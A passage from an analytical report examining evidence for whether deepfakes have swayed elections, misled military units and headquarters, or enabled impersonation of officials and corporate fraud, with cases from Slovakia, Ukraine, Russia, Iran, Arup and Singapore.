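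This is a good reason not to assume that Slovaks see as little misinformation as Americans, but a weaker reason to worry about deepfakes in particular, because people in a low-trust country already have plenty of ordinary misinformation to choose from. During the campaign, Fico posted a video calling Ukrainian soldiers "pure fascists". It got tens of thousands of interactions and coverage in major news outlets without AI. To show that more realistic fakes matter in such countries, researchers would have to find that a realistic clip persuades people there who are not persuaded by a crude one or a plain assertion.

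De Nadal and Jančárik also reply that politicians spread fakes themselves. People who never look for misinformation may still follow a politician or read news reports about what politicians post. In Slovakia, Marček's posts accounted for about half of the recorded views on Facebook. Politicians can also avoid responsibility by claiming that they believed the clip or have forgotten it. Harabin told reporters that he didn't remember sharing it, and Marček said that he received about 300 messages and posted what he liked. This reply weakens the claim that misinformation reaches only those who seek it, but it does less to show that fakes change votes, because most of a politician's followers probably agree with the politician already.

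*Generative Propaganda* attributes the shortage of deceptive fakes to their makers' fear of the consequences. It contrasts this with explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, which it attributes to Simon and colleagues and to Kapoor and Narayanan, although both groups put more weight on demand. If demand is the main limit, better generators should change little, but if fear of punishment is the limit, deceptive fakes should become more common wherever their makers expect to stay anonymous or work from abroad. The Slovak clip would fit the fear explanation, since its maker remains unidentified. A prosecutor declined to investigate in January 2024, but Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023, updated March 2024) welcomed a later decision to look into the case.

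## What deepfakes have done in wars

Unlike a fake scandal before an election, a fake order in wartime can target a handful of people instead of millions, and they may need to believe it for only a few minutes. Even so, there seems to be no published evidence that an enemy's deepfake has deceived a military unit into surrendering, retreating or attacking. In the closest documented case to an operational effect, Russian videos may have deceived Russia's own army. In 2026 Russian bloggers and military units published AI-altered videos of Ukrainian villages that Russia had not captured. According to one Russian blogger, headquarters believed such videos and sent soldiers into those places.

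### Calls to surrender

The Zelensky surrender video failed even though it seemed to come from a source Ukrainians knew. Hackers posted it on the website of Ukraine 24, a national television channel, and ran a surrender message in the scrolling text of the channel's live broadcast. But Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications had warned the public on 2 March 2022, two weeks before the video appeared, to expect a fake of this kind. Zelensky replied with his own video, in which he said that the only soldiers he would ask to lay down their arms were Russian.

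Nobody seems to have identified a Ukrainian unit that obeyed the fake. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels admitted that the video was fake but boasted that it had made some troops surrender, according to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024). The channels had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Soldiers also surrender for ordinary reasons, such as running out of ammunition, so a surrender on the same day would not be enough to support the claim. Better evidence would be prisoners who said the video had persuaded them, or a unit's messages from that afternoon.

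The early warning, the exceptionally crude fakery and Zelensky's very quick response might each have been enough to make the video fail. A convincing fake that appeared while the president was out of contact would be a harder test.

On 5 June 2023 hackers made radio and television stations in several Russian regions near the Ukrainian border broadcast an emergency address in what sounded like President Vladimir Putin's voice. The speaker announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded, declared martial law and a general mobilisation, and told residents to evacuate deeper into Russia. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said there had been no such address and blamed a hack.

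This fake was better designed than the surrender video in one respect, because it asked frightened people to do something that already made sense to them. Fighters based in Ukraine had been raiding the Belgorod region for two weeks, and thousands of residents had already left the border town of Shebekino. This also makes the fake's effect hard to establish, since a family that drove away on the evening of 5 June might have left because of the shelling rather than the broadcast. Nobody appears to have published evidence that the address caused an evacuation or moved any troops.

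Other fakes were meant to turn Ukrainians against each other. In November 2023 pro-Kremlin sources released three videos in which General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, seemed to accuse Zelensky of killing the general's aide and to warn that he might die too. DFRLab noted awkward gestures and facial expressions, but also a clear improvement on the surrender video. Zelensky dismissed Zaluzhnyi three months later, but the two men had already disagreed in public about how the war was going, so the dismissal is not evidence that the videos worked.

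A forger can also avoid a denial by inventing the person on screen. During the battle for the city of Pokrovsk in late 2025, pro-Russian accounts spread dozens of AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers handing over their weapons or weeping on their way to the front, according to AFP's report in Prothom Alo, *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war* (2025). DW also found that viral clips of crying Ukrainian soldiers were entirely fake. Unlike the surrender video, these clips showed no real person who could come forward to contradict them. But an anonymous soldier can't give orders, so the clips could affect the fighting only by gradually lowering morale. Carole Grimaud, a researcher at Aix-Marseille University, thought that repetition might change people's perceptions but that the effect on individuals was hard to measure, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia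 floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025).

Naming a unit makes a fake more alarming but easier to refute. Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall* describes a video in which soldiers of Ukraine's 81st brigade seemed to surrender and raise a Russian flag in the village of Piskunivka. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation responded that the footage was AI-generated.

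In August 2026 pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender and peace talks. The website gen-ai.news (2026) reports in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks. It argues that such clips don't have to fool every viewer, because even partial belief can create doubt. That is possible, but the view count isn't evidence of it. Many people who follow pro-Kremlin channels already want Ukraine to give in, and some of them are not Ukrainian. Lawmakers also have no authority to order soldiers to surrender, so the most the clips could do directly was make surrender seem more respectable.

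### The Israel–Iran war of June 2025

Over 70% of the false content that fact-checkers found during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran was real material taken out of context, and about a fifth was made with AI. These figures come from the Israeli Internet Association's study of 592 fact-checks, mentioned earlier. The checks were written in 17 languages by 50 organisations in 23 countries.

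The Jerusalem Post gives a more detailed breakdown, in which one item can belong to several categories:

| Feature of the false content | Share |
|---|---|
| Presented with a false date | 76% |
| Framed misleadingly | 71% |
| Presented with a false location | 63% |
| Entirely fabricated | 15% |
| Impersonated an official body | 2% |

The share that was entirely fabricated is smaller than the share made with AI, possibly because people also put false captions on old AI pictures. *The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, describes an AI picture of a crater that an art account had posted before the war and that others later shared as the result of an Iranian strike.

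These percentages describe fact-checks, which are not a random sample of what people saw. A clip that ten organisations checked may count ten times, and a fake that nobody checked doesn't count at all. The result also depends on which countries had active fact-checkers. The Israeli groups FakeReporter and Bodkim published 58 checks between them, and the Jordanian organisation Misbar published 134. The study also doesn't weight the items by audience size.

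The AI-made items were more one-sided than the rest. Of all the false content, 72% favored Iran and 24% favored Israel, but 90% of the AI-made content favored Iran. Most of the false material exaggerated destruction or military strength. 44% of it showed damage to buildings and infrastructure, and 39% showed explosions, fire or smoke. One reason to use AI for this is that a forger can create a picture of a specific event when no real footage of it exists. For example, a forger could reuse old footage of a burning building, but not of an Israeli F-35 shot down by Iran, because Iran had never shot one down.

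When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June, Factnameh's staff expected the usual recycled pictures but found none, because residents were posting plenty of real ones, which some people wrongly called fake. AI-made clips began to spread after Iran fired missiles back at Israel. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted a video of a ruined Tel Aviv that came from a TikTok account specialising in AI-made scenes of destruction. Factnameh concludes that this was the first major war in which generative AI played a central role in shaping public perception. The Israeli study supports a more limited claim, that AI had become a common way to make false war footage but was still far less common than miscaptioning.

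The false F-35 story lasted longest. Iranian state television showed AI-generated wreckage with untouched grass around it, and officials repeated the claim for weeks. On 10 July state television withdrew the claim and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

The military effect of such a picture is easier to judge by asking who could have acted on it. Israel's air force knew how many aircraft it had lost, so the picture could not have misled its commanders about that. It might have led Iranian commanders to overrate their own air defences and leave them where they were, but nothing in Factnameh's account suggests that it did. The picture probably deceived some Iranian viewers about how the war was going, which may have been its only purpose.

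### What the 2026 Iran war added

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and fakes of explosions in Tel Aviv and of strikes on American warships soon spread online. Brookings (2026) tried to measure the change in AI fakes by searching X's Community Notes for AI-related words. More than 5,000 notes had used such words since the war began, making up about 7–8% of all notes over two months, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 American election.

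The increase is large, but it measures how often users mentioned AI rather than how often anyone used it. Some of the notes may have wrongly called real footage AI-made. The search also included general words such as "bot" and "palm", and it covered notes on subjects other than the war. Mentions were already rising before February, partly because of a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and violence involving immigration officers in Minnesota. Even at 8%, the notes on more than nine in ten disputed posts didn't mention AI.

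False satellite pictures were a more distinctive feature of this war. The Tehran Times posted what it presented as satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had destroyed. Investigators found that AI had generated the images, and the post got almost a million views, according to Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). Most people can't easily judge a satellite picture, and many associate such pictures with intelligence agencies and careful investigators. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual investigations at the Guardian, warned that governments' supporters were using them to make official accounts look verified. The fake images don't prove that the real radar was undamaged.

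Commercial satellite companies were also restricting access to their pictures of the Middle East. Journalists who would normally have compared a suspicious image with a new one from another company had to wait longer or do without. A false picture can therefore take longer to disprove in a war than in peacetime, even if it is no more convincing.

A fake image of damage is more dangerous to the side that fired the weapon, because it often can't inspect the target. American commanders could check on their own radar by calling the base, but if Iranian planners had believed it was destroyed, they might have sent the next drones through the area it covered. Nobody has reported that this happened, and neither Brookings nor the Reuters Institute describes a commander on either side making a decision because of a fake.

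Brookings suggests that Iran wanted to reduce support for the war among an already divided American public. To show that fakes helped reduce it, researchers would have to separate their effect from those of casualties, fuel prices and opposition to the war itself. The clearest effect so far is on people who check evidence. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes had not changed his team's findings about possible war crimes but had slowed its work. In the same war, a rumour that Netanyahu was dead led him to make at least one video to show that he was alive.

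### How Russian sources faked the capture of villages

The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) is the most detailed record of deepfakes about the battlefield. The institute, a research organisation in Washington, maps the front line each day from public sources. Between 1 June and 30 August 2026, its analysts found at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos of Russian soldiers with flags. They counted at least eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software classified at least ten of the videos as AI-altered with high confidence.

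A Russian blogger known as Admin explained in a Telegram post how to fake a video of a Russian soldier waving a flag in a village that his unit was supposed to capture. A drone operator films a short video over the village with a Mavic, a small commercial drone, and AI then adds the soldier and the flag. The Finnish journalist Rydman (2026) summarised the post in *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn*, using a translation by the historian Chris Owen.

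The method defeats the usual check of comparing a video with satellite pictures, because the drone really did film the village. Some bloggers published maps to help people find the spot. Only the soldier and the flag are false, and the makers show them only briefly by zooming, panning or cutting to another shot.

The ten software results are useful, but some of the visible mistakes are stronger evidence that the clips are fake. In a clip from the village of Mykolaipillya, a Russian flag melts into a roof, which no camera fault would explain. The software results are less certain because detectors did badly on altered and compressed real footage in the tests described earlier. The software could easily have missed fakes among the other 25 videos, as the institute points out, and it could also have wrongly flagged a few real ones.

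A flag video can be real even if Ukraine controls the village, because Russian soldiers have slipped into Ukrainian-held villages and raised flags there. However, even a brief visit is unlikely when the village is many kilometres from the front line. The blogger Voin DV credited Russia's 36th brigade with capturing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres ahead of Russia's forward positions.

The best-known clip appeared on 27 July on Divgen, a Telegram channel with more than 75,000 subscribers. It claimed that Russia's 127th regiment had taken Bilyi Kolodiaz, in the Kharkiv region. According to The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains*, the volunteer project GeoConfirmed verified the location but noticed that the soldier in the clip disappears for no visible reason, followed by his flag. Another researcher compared the soldier with a satellite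 image and calculated that he would have been three metres wide. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, said that Ukraine still held the whole settlement.

The 35 videos feature at least ten Russian regiments and brigades. Bloggers published many of the clips and may have altered some themselves, so not all ten units necessarily made them. The Institute for the Study of War thinks several bloggers and some units started the practice on their own. It also describes the clips as part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both could be true if units and bloggers make the clips and officials choose to use them. At least two suspected fakes appeared on the 3rd Combined Arms Army's Telegram channel, and the Defence Ministry's channel carried others.

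The difference matters for judging who was the target. A unit that wants to impress its headquarters has a reason to deceive its own commanders, which is likely to lead to bad orders. That is less likely when a ministry wants to impress foreigners, because the ministry may know that the village is still Ukrainian.

### The reported dismissals

On 30 July, three days after the Bilyi Kolodiaz clip appeared, a Telegram channel that covers Russia's northern forces reported that their commander, Colonel General Yevgeny Nikiforov, had dismissed the commanders of the 127th regiment and its 1st battalion. The Institute for the Study of War treats this as an example of Russian commanders punishing subordinates for using AI-altered footage, but its only source for the dismissals is that post.

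Some details conflict or remain unclear. Divgen had credited the regiment's 3rd battalion with taking the village, not the 1st. Another blogger, Anatoliy Radov, suggested that the original footage had come from a private chat used by the unit's commander and that somebody had altered it afterwards. If so, it is unclear who altered it. About a week after the clip appeared, Russia's Defence Ministry announced the capture of Bilyi Kolodiaz anyway, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian troops were still about 10 kilometres away.

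If Nikiforov did dismiss the officers over the clip, the ministry either didn't learn of his reasons or didn't care. The dismissals would also be poor evidence that the fake deceived headquarters, because to punish officers for a false video he must have realised within three days that it was false. They would show that the clip had consequences for the people who used it, but not that it affected military operations.

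Two other reports are similar. On 23 July the Russian channel Donetskaya Pekhota wrote that a commander in the south had hidden the loss of several square kilometres by sending flag videos to his superiors, until one showed a soldier whose legs didn't touch the ground. The channel claimed more directly that somebody had used AI to deceive a headquarters for some time, but it didn't name the commander or publish the video. On 5 December the military analyst Rob Lee said Russia had recently removed a regiment's commander near Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) connects the removal with AI-altered videos. The institute's analysts accepted the report only conditionally and could not tell whether it was an isolated case.

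### From false reports to false orders

In November 2026, the Financial Times published an unnamed source's account of how claims of captured settlements reach Putin. An officer who claims a settlement boasts to a colonel, who boasts to a general, until the claim reaches the General Staff and then Putin. Officers then write new orders that assume Russia holds the settlement and tell troops to take the next objective. The source said both sides suffer enormous losses as a result, according to *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине* (UNN, 2026), a Ukrainian news agency's summary of the article.

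The source seems to have been describing outdated reports of real advances, although people have read this as confirmation that deepfakes produce bad orders. The New Voice of Ukraine quotes the source as saying that by the time officers finish reporting a capture up the chain, "our troops are already retreating". Troops can retreat from a village only if they had reached it, so the example is a real or partial advance that was out of date by the time Moscow heard of it. The AI clips, by contrast, show soldiers who were never there. Both kinds of false report could lead to the same bad order, but the quote is evidence only of the outdated kind.

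UNN's headline states that Russian generals have begun showing Putin AI-edited videos of victories, but the article says only that they probably pass such videos to him.

Admin's Telegram post is the clearest claim that an AI clip led to an attack. He wrote that a battalion sends up a false report, the regiment's commander unknowingly passes it on, and the staff plans as if Russia controls the area. People then go there and get beaten, he wrote. He also said that he had once repeated an official announcement of a village's capture, and soldiers at the front then told him the Ukrainians were still there.

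Admin may well know soldiers who have been through this, but Rydman's summary gives no village, date or unit for the attack he describes, so nobody can check his account against maps or casualty records. If his contacts were right, his experience with the official announcement shows that the announcement was wrong, but not that a video caused the mistake or that an attack followed.

The Dobropillya case shows how hard it is to tell deception from propaganda. In October, commanders told Putin their troops had taken the town, and he announced it. The Defence Ministry released a clip of a soldier waving a flag from a damaged building. Ruslan Leviev, who leads the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, noticed that the flag suddenly changes position, as if somebody had attached it to the pole by its other edge. Nearly three weeks after Putin's announcement, Ukrainian troops still held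 their lines in the town. Putin may have believed his commanders, and the clip may have helped to persuade him. The ministry may equally have wanted footage for an announcement he had already decided to make.

### Testing the case step by step

The table applies the six steps from the beginning of this report, taking a Russian headquarters as the target.

| Step | Evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
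| 1. Someone makes the clip | Vanishing soldiers, a melting flag, software results | The videos themselves, which anyone can examine |
| 2. The clip circulates | Posts by bloggers, military units and the Defence Ministry | The posts themselves |
| 3. It reaches headquarters | Claims that commanders sent clips to their superiors | Telegram posts |
| 4. Headquarters believes it | Admin's account of staffs planning on false captures | One blogger |
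| 5. Headquarters gives an order because of it | The same account, and a Financial Times source on false reports in general | One blogger and one unnamed person |
| 6. The order changes the outcome | Claims of heavy losses | The same two people |

Analysts can confirm the first two steps from public material, but the later steps depend on claims that outsiders can't check. The official clips show that somebody in the ministry's press operation had the footage, but not that the people who plan attacks had it.

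Better access might not solve another problem with the fourth step, which is that officers may pass on reports they don't believe. Russian bloggers call inflated reports "pretty reports", and one of them wrote in November that the high command encourages them by promoting the officers who send them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin uses fabricated battlefield reports to push maximalist demands in Ukraine talks* (2026). A colonel who suspects that a clip is fake but forwards it to please a general has not been deceived. If the general then orders an attack from the imaginary position because nobody dares to object, soldiers may die without any officer having believed the clip, which would have served as an excuse.

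The Institute for the Study of War concluded from that blogger's account that senior commanders probably have a badly distorted picture of the front. This is a reasonable inference about the effect of false reports in general, but it doesn't show how much of the distortion comes from AI.

One well-documented case would considerably strengthen the evidence for the later steps. It would need a clip with a known date, a later headquarters map that marked the village as Russian because of that clip, and an order that sent a named unit through the village. Captured papers, intercepted messages or interviews with prisoners could supply these. Ukraine's forces might already have such evidence, since they fight the units concerned, but they also have an interest in making Russian commanders look foolish.

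### Whether the clips influenced negotiations

Foreign governments are another possible target. On 3 July 2026 Putin met several commanders and greatly exaggerated Russia's advances in the town of Kostyantynivka. That day and the next, Russian sources posted at least four suspected or confirmed fakes of soldiers raising flags there. Putin's aide Yuriy Ushakov then said that Putin had emphasised the town's capture in a call with President Trump on 4 July.

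The timing suggests that the clips and the call served the same purpose, but Ushakov didn't say in his statement that Putin showed Trump a video or that Trump believed him. The American government also has its own satellites and intelligence reports, and military deception manuals warn planners about such independent sources. Russian officials used exaggerated claims again at talks with the United States and Ukraine in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, according to the institute. Nobody has identified a concession that the United States or Ukraine made because of these claims.

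### What AI added to an old practice

Russian commanders had been reporting false victories long before these clips. In November 2025 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, told Putin that his troops had captured Kupyansk. The monitoring project DeepState found that Ukraine still controlled most of the city, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported. In June 2026 two former senior officials told the Financial Times that Putin was increasingly deluded about Russia's progress, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Former top officials say Putin being misled about progress of war* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War had first documented an AI flag video less than two weeks earlier, on 11 June, so the clips can hardly explain a delusion that had been growing for some time.

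The 36th brigade is a smaller example of the same continuity. In March 2026 the Ukrainian military observer Kostyantyn Mashovets reported that the brigade's superiors had investigated it and found that it exaggerated how much ground it held. About three months later, Voin DV began using AI-altered videos to credit the brigade with captures.

Russian units had also staged flag-raisings with real soldiers since at least September 2025. Small groups crept between Ukrainian positions, reached the edge of a village, unfolded a flag for a drone camera and tried to escape. Many died soon afterwards, according to *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War*, an article by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The video was genuine but was used to claim, falsely, that Russia controlled the village. Sources in Ukraine's military command told BBC News Ukraine in September 2026 that staging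 flag-raisings with soldiers was still Russia's main tactic, and that units turned to AI when they couldn't get even a small group into a settlement.

Old footage can serve the same purpose as a deepfake. In August 2026 Voin DV answered a Ukrainian announcement of 26 liberated villages with a large batch of flag videos. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that some were probably made or altered with AI and others were older recordings presented as new. In September Russia's Defence Ministry published footage from 2025 as if it were current, to deny that Ukraine had retaken several settlements, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia publishes old videos to deny Ukrainian liberation of frontline settlements* (2026).

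The size of the false claims also suggests that the clips explain only a small part of them. Putin said that Russia had captured 1,301 square kilometres in September 2026. The Institute for the Study of War estimated 176, and a pro-Russian mapping project estimated 177. If there were 14 AI clips in September, as there were in August, each would have had to account for about 80 square kilometres of the difference, an area roughly nine kilometres across. Even with three times as many clips, each would have had to account for about 27. Most of the exaggeration must have come from ordinary false reporting, or from Moscow itself.

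To measure how much an AI video contributed to a bad order, investigators would need to know what headquarters would have done without it. Suppose commanders send up ten false reports of captures, each with an AI video, and the staff believes them all. If the staff would have believed eight of them on the commander's word alone, the videos caused only two of the ten mistakes. Without AI, a commander might also have sent real soldiers to raise a flag, creating the same false belief.

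AI is most likely to have made a difference where headquarters demanded a video and no soldier could reach the village. Clips of supposed captures far beyond the front line best fit this description. They are also the easiest to doubt, because a staff officer has to believe that a unit stuck for months suddenly advanced 10 kilometres.

It isn't clear whether the fakes have saved Russian lives or led to more deaths, because nobody has counted the deaths they prevented or caused. Each AI-generated soldier may replace a real one who would probably have died carrying a flag into a Ukrainian village. But if the clip then convinces headquarters staff that the village is safe, a whole platoon may drive into it.

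The clips have had a better-documented effect on outside analysts. A video of a flag in the right place used to be good evidence that a Russian soldier had at least been there, but now it may show only that a drone flew over. The institute warned in December that analysts need reliable ways to keep AI-made footage out of their assessments. Katola (2026) reported in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that fakes were still appearing in November, when a blogger posted a video of a supposed artillery strike in the town of Druzhkivka that the institute considered AI-doctored. More careful analysts will mistake fewer false advances for real ones, but they may take longer to recognise a real advance.

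## Impersonating officials in calls and messages

The flag videos that may have misled Russian headquarters were public, so volunteers could examine them and point out the vanishing soldiers. Someone who receives a private call must judge the voice without such help, and usually feels obliged to reply at once.

Calls also leave different evidence. The target can report what the caller wanted, and bank records may show what the target did. But outsiders often have no recording of the impostor to test, so showing that AI was involved can be harder than showing that the deception worked.

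### Politicians and their advisers

On 19 September 2024, the office of Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received an email from someone claiming to be Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. In the Zoom call that followed, the caller looked and sounded like Kuleba had in past meetings with Cardin and his staff, according to a Senate security notice quoted in NBC News' *Sen. Ben Cardin says he was targeted by apparent deepfake call* (2024). The caller asked about the coming American election and whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, adding "I need to know your answer". This seemed out of character, so Cardin and his staff ended the call. The State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

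That confirmation shows that the call was an impersonation, but not how it was done. Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation*, the first report of the call, says its sources believed the voice was AI-generated, and Stars and Stripes (2024) says the call was probably a deepfake. None of the three reports mentions Cardin revealing any secrets. Kuleba was "99 percent sure" that Russian pranksters were responsible.

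He probably meant Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, a Russian duo known as Vovan and Lexus. They made most of the hoax calls to leaders catalogued in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Playing Telephone* (2024). According to Sawt Beirut International, they had fooled Cardin before, when one of them posed as France's foreign minister and got him to discuss Prince Harry and Meghan's television interview. In 2018 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, spoke for 18 minutes to a man claiming to be Armenia's prime minister. So impostors were reaching senior politicians well before good voice clones were easy to make.

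The impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, offers firmer evidence of AI use but weaker evidence that anyone was deceived. In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account in his name on Signal, a messaging app, and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails in an AI-generated voice, according to a State Department cable described in Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) reports that the department thought the impostor was trying to manipulate the recipients. On 3 July the department warned all US embassies and consulates.

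A week later, Goldman (2025) noted in Fortune that there was no public evidence the messages had worked on anyone. Reuters ran the story under the headline *Cable reveals fake Marco Rubio with AI voice tricked global diplomats, FMs* (2025), but reported only that the impersonator had contacted them.

Also in 2025, senators, governors and business leaders received texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. AM 920 The Answer reported in *US government is investigating messages impersonating Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles* that some people heard a voice like hers and that the impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone. The stolen contacts may have been as useful as the voice, because they identified people who would expect to hear from her. The White House confirmed an investigation, so the impersonation is well established,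 but a human mimic could have produced the voice, and receiving a call doesn't show that the recipient believed it.

### Cases from 2026

On 1 July 2026 Vovan and Lexus published a call with Deividas Matulionis, the Lithuanian president's national security adviser. One of them had posed as Rustem Umerov, then secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. Matulionis told the caller that Lithuania did not blame Ukraine for drones straying into Lithuanian territory and planned to strengthen its air defences with help from Ukrainian specialists, according to Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* (2026). Matulionis confirmed the conversation but said he had disclosed nothing secret.

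Of the political cases, this one has the best evidence that the target believed the impersonation. Matulionis knew Umerov and said he had been "almost certain" that he was talking to him, according to RazomUA's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It*. The article treats the call as the first confirmed case of a voice clone deceiving somebody who knew the speaker, but Matulionis inferred that AI was used from how convincing the voice was. A clone is plausible, since listeners in experiments often mistook clones for the real speaker. However, the original voice is hard to check because the pranksters released the conversation dubbed into Russian, as Lrytas' *Russian provocateurs deceived Nausėda's advisor* (2026) reports.

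It is also unclear when he learned the truth. RazomUA reports that he stayed convinced for nearly three months, which doesn't fit a call in May and a recording released on 1 July. Nasha Niva reports only that the Lithuanians checked with Ukrainian officials at some point after the conversation. The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT reported that Matulionis blamed Russia's special services. In October Umerov, by then head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, warned that unknown people were contacting foreign partners in his name. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that he asked partners to check through official channels instead of replying.

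The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, exchanged a few texts in 2026 with someone posing as Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, before growing suspicious and reporting it to the security authorities. The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump’s chief of staff* (2026) reports that an official described the messages as insignificant. The impostor got into conversation with a head of government without using a deepfaked voice or picture.

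In November, Glavcom's *Росіяни видали себе за українських посадовців і обманули OpenAI* (2026) reported that Russians posing as Ukrainian officials had talked to OpenAI representatives for 17 minutes about military cooperation with Ukraine and the company's contacts with the Pentagon. The length of the call is not evidence that they used AI, since the impostor's call with Johnson in 2018 was a minute longer.

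### Fake meetings that cost millions

The best-documented case of an impersonation leading to a costly action comes from business. In mid-January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He then joined a video conference with what looked like that officer and other colleagues. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), according to the South China Morning Post. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that the employee discovered the fraud only when he contacted headquarters.

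In this case, the evidence covers every step from the fake to the loss. There is also some evidence that the deepfake was decisive, because the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, according to Fortune (2024). If the written message caused those doubts, as seems likely, it would probably have failed without the video call.

A similar fraud in Singapore used the faces of politicians. In 2026 a businessman received a WhatsApp message, apparently from the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email asked for urgent funding because of the situation in the Strait of Hormuz and included a forged government guarantee. After a Zoom call with fake officials, he transferred at least S$4.9 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026).

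The police later obtained footage of the conference, which ended with a deepfake of Wong acknowledging the victim's attendance. But the speakers' lips didn't match their words, and all the speech came from one Zoom account, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The police concluded that the fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance. If so, asking one of the supposed ministers an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud.

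Some of this also applies to military orders, because soldiers too obey superiors, keep secrets and work under time pressure. A group call could mislead them in the same way, since several people would seem to confirm the story even though one forger controlled them all.

Arup's employee took instructions over an ordinary video call, but armies usually send important orders over closed networks and require the sender to prove who they are, for example with a reply from a code list that both sides hold. A commander can also check with a higher headquarters or a neighbouring unit. A forger would need access to the network and the codes as well as a good voice clone.

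Those protections are weaker if a unit has lost its normal communications and takes orders by phone or messaging app. The Arup fraudsters also had to keep up the deception for a week, whereas a unit can abandon a position within an hour and may be unable to retake it. But fraudsters can try hundreds of companies and profit if one pays, while an enemy who needs a particular brigade to move may get only one attempt. The Arup case shows that such an attempt can succeed, but it doesn't show how often attempts succeed.

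### The false Klitschko and the false Volkov

In June 2022 several European mayors held video calls with a man they took for Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Franziska Giffey, the mayor of Berlin, noticed nothing unusual in the first 15 minutes. The caller then suggested that Germany send Ukrainian refugees home to help defend the country. According to the Washington Examiner's *European mayors fooled by deepfake of Kyiv Mayor Vitali Klitschko*, Giffey's office contacted the Ukrainian ambassador during a break, and he checked with Kyiv and confirmed that the call was fake. The mayor of Budapest ended his call after some strange questions. Vienna's mayor did not suspect anything and tweeted about the conversation, according to Digital Watch's *European mayors fooled into calls with fake Kyiv mayor*.

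Berlin's government said there had been no sign that the caller was not a real person, and added, "Apparently, it is a deepfake." It inferred this from how convincing the picture looked. Two days after Giffey's call, the journalist Daniel Laufer challenged the deepfake explanation. He had found a real interview with Klitschko from that April, with frames that matched published images of the call. Fortune (2022) reported his doubts the next day.

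Laufer argued that a deepfake would have changed the frames so that they no longer matched. His argument holds only if the mouth matches as well as the background, since a lip-synced fake such as the Chaudhry clip also keeps most of the original frame. He had only a few images to compare, so he could not rule out AI for the whole call. But the evidence better supports re-edited real footage, which would make the call a cheapfake. Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022) also describes the footage as manipulated rather than generated.

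The impersonation of Leonid Volkov, chief of staff to the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, was simpler still. On 21 April 2021 Latvian television broadcast an interview in which Volkov seemed to announce a new campaign manager. Hours later it retracted the interview and blamed deepfake technology, according to Meduza (2021). Volkov also blamed deepfakes, writing, "Welcome to the deepfake era." Members of parliament from Britain and the Baltic states had also held calls with the impostor.

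On 30 April The Verge, an American technology site, reported a different explanation. Vovan and Lexus said they had used only make-up and obscure camera angles. In the report, which Zeus News reproduces, Kuznetsov introduced Stolyarov to the journalist as Volkov on a video call. Hoaxers are unreliable sources, but this explanation requires only a passable lookalike. The pair still use disguises, and EUvsDisinfo, an EU project on Russian disinformation, describes Stolyarov wearing a fake moustache to fool the exiled Iranian Reza Pahlavi while posing as a German government adviser.

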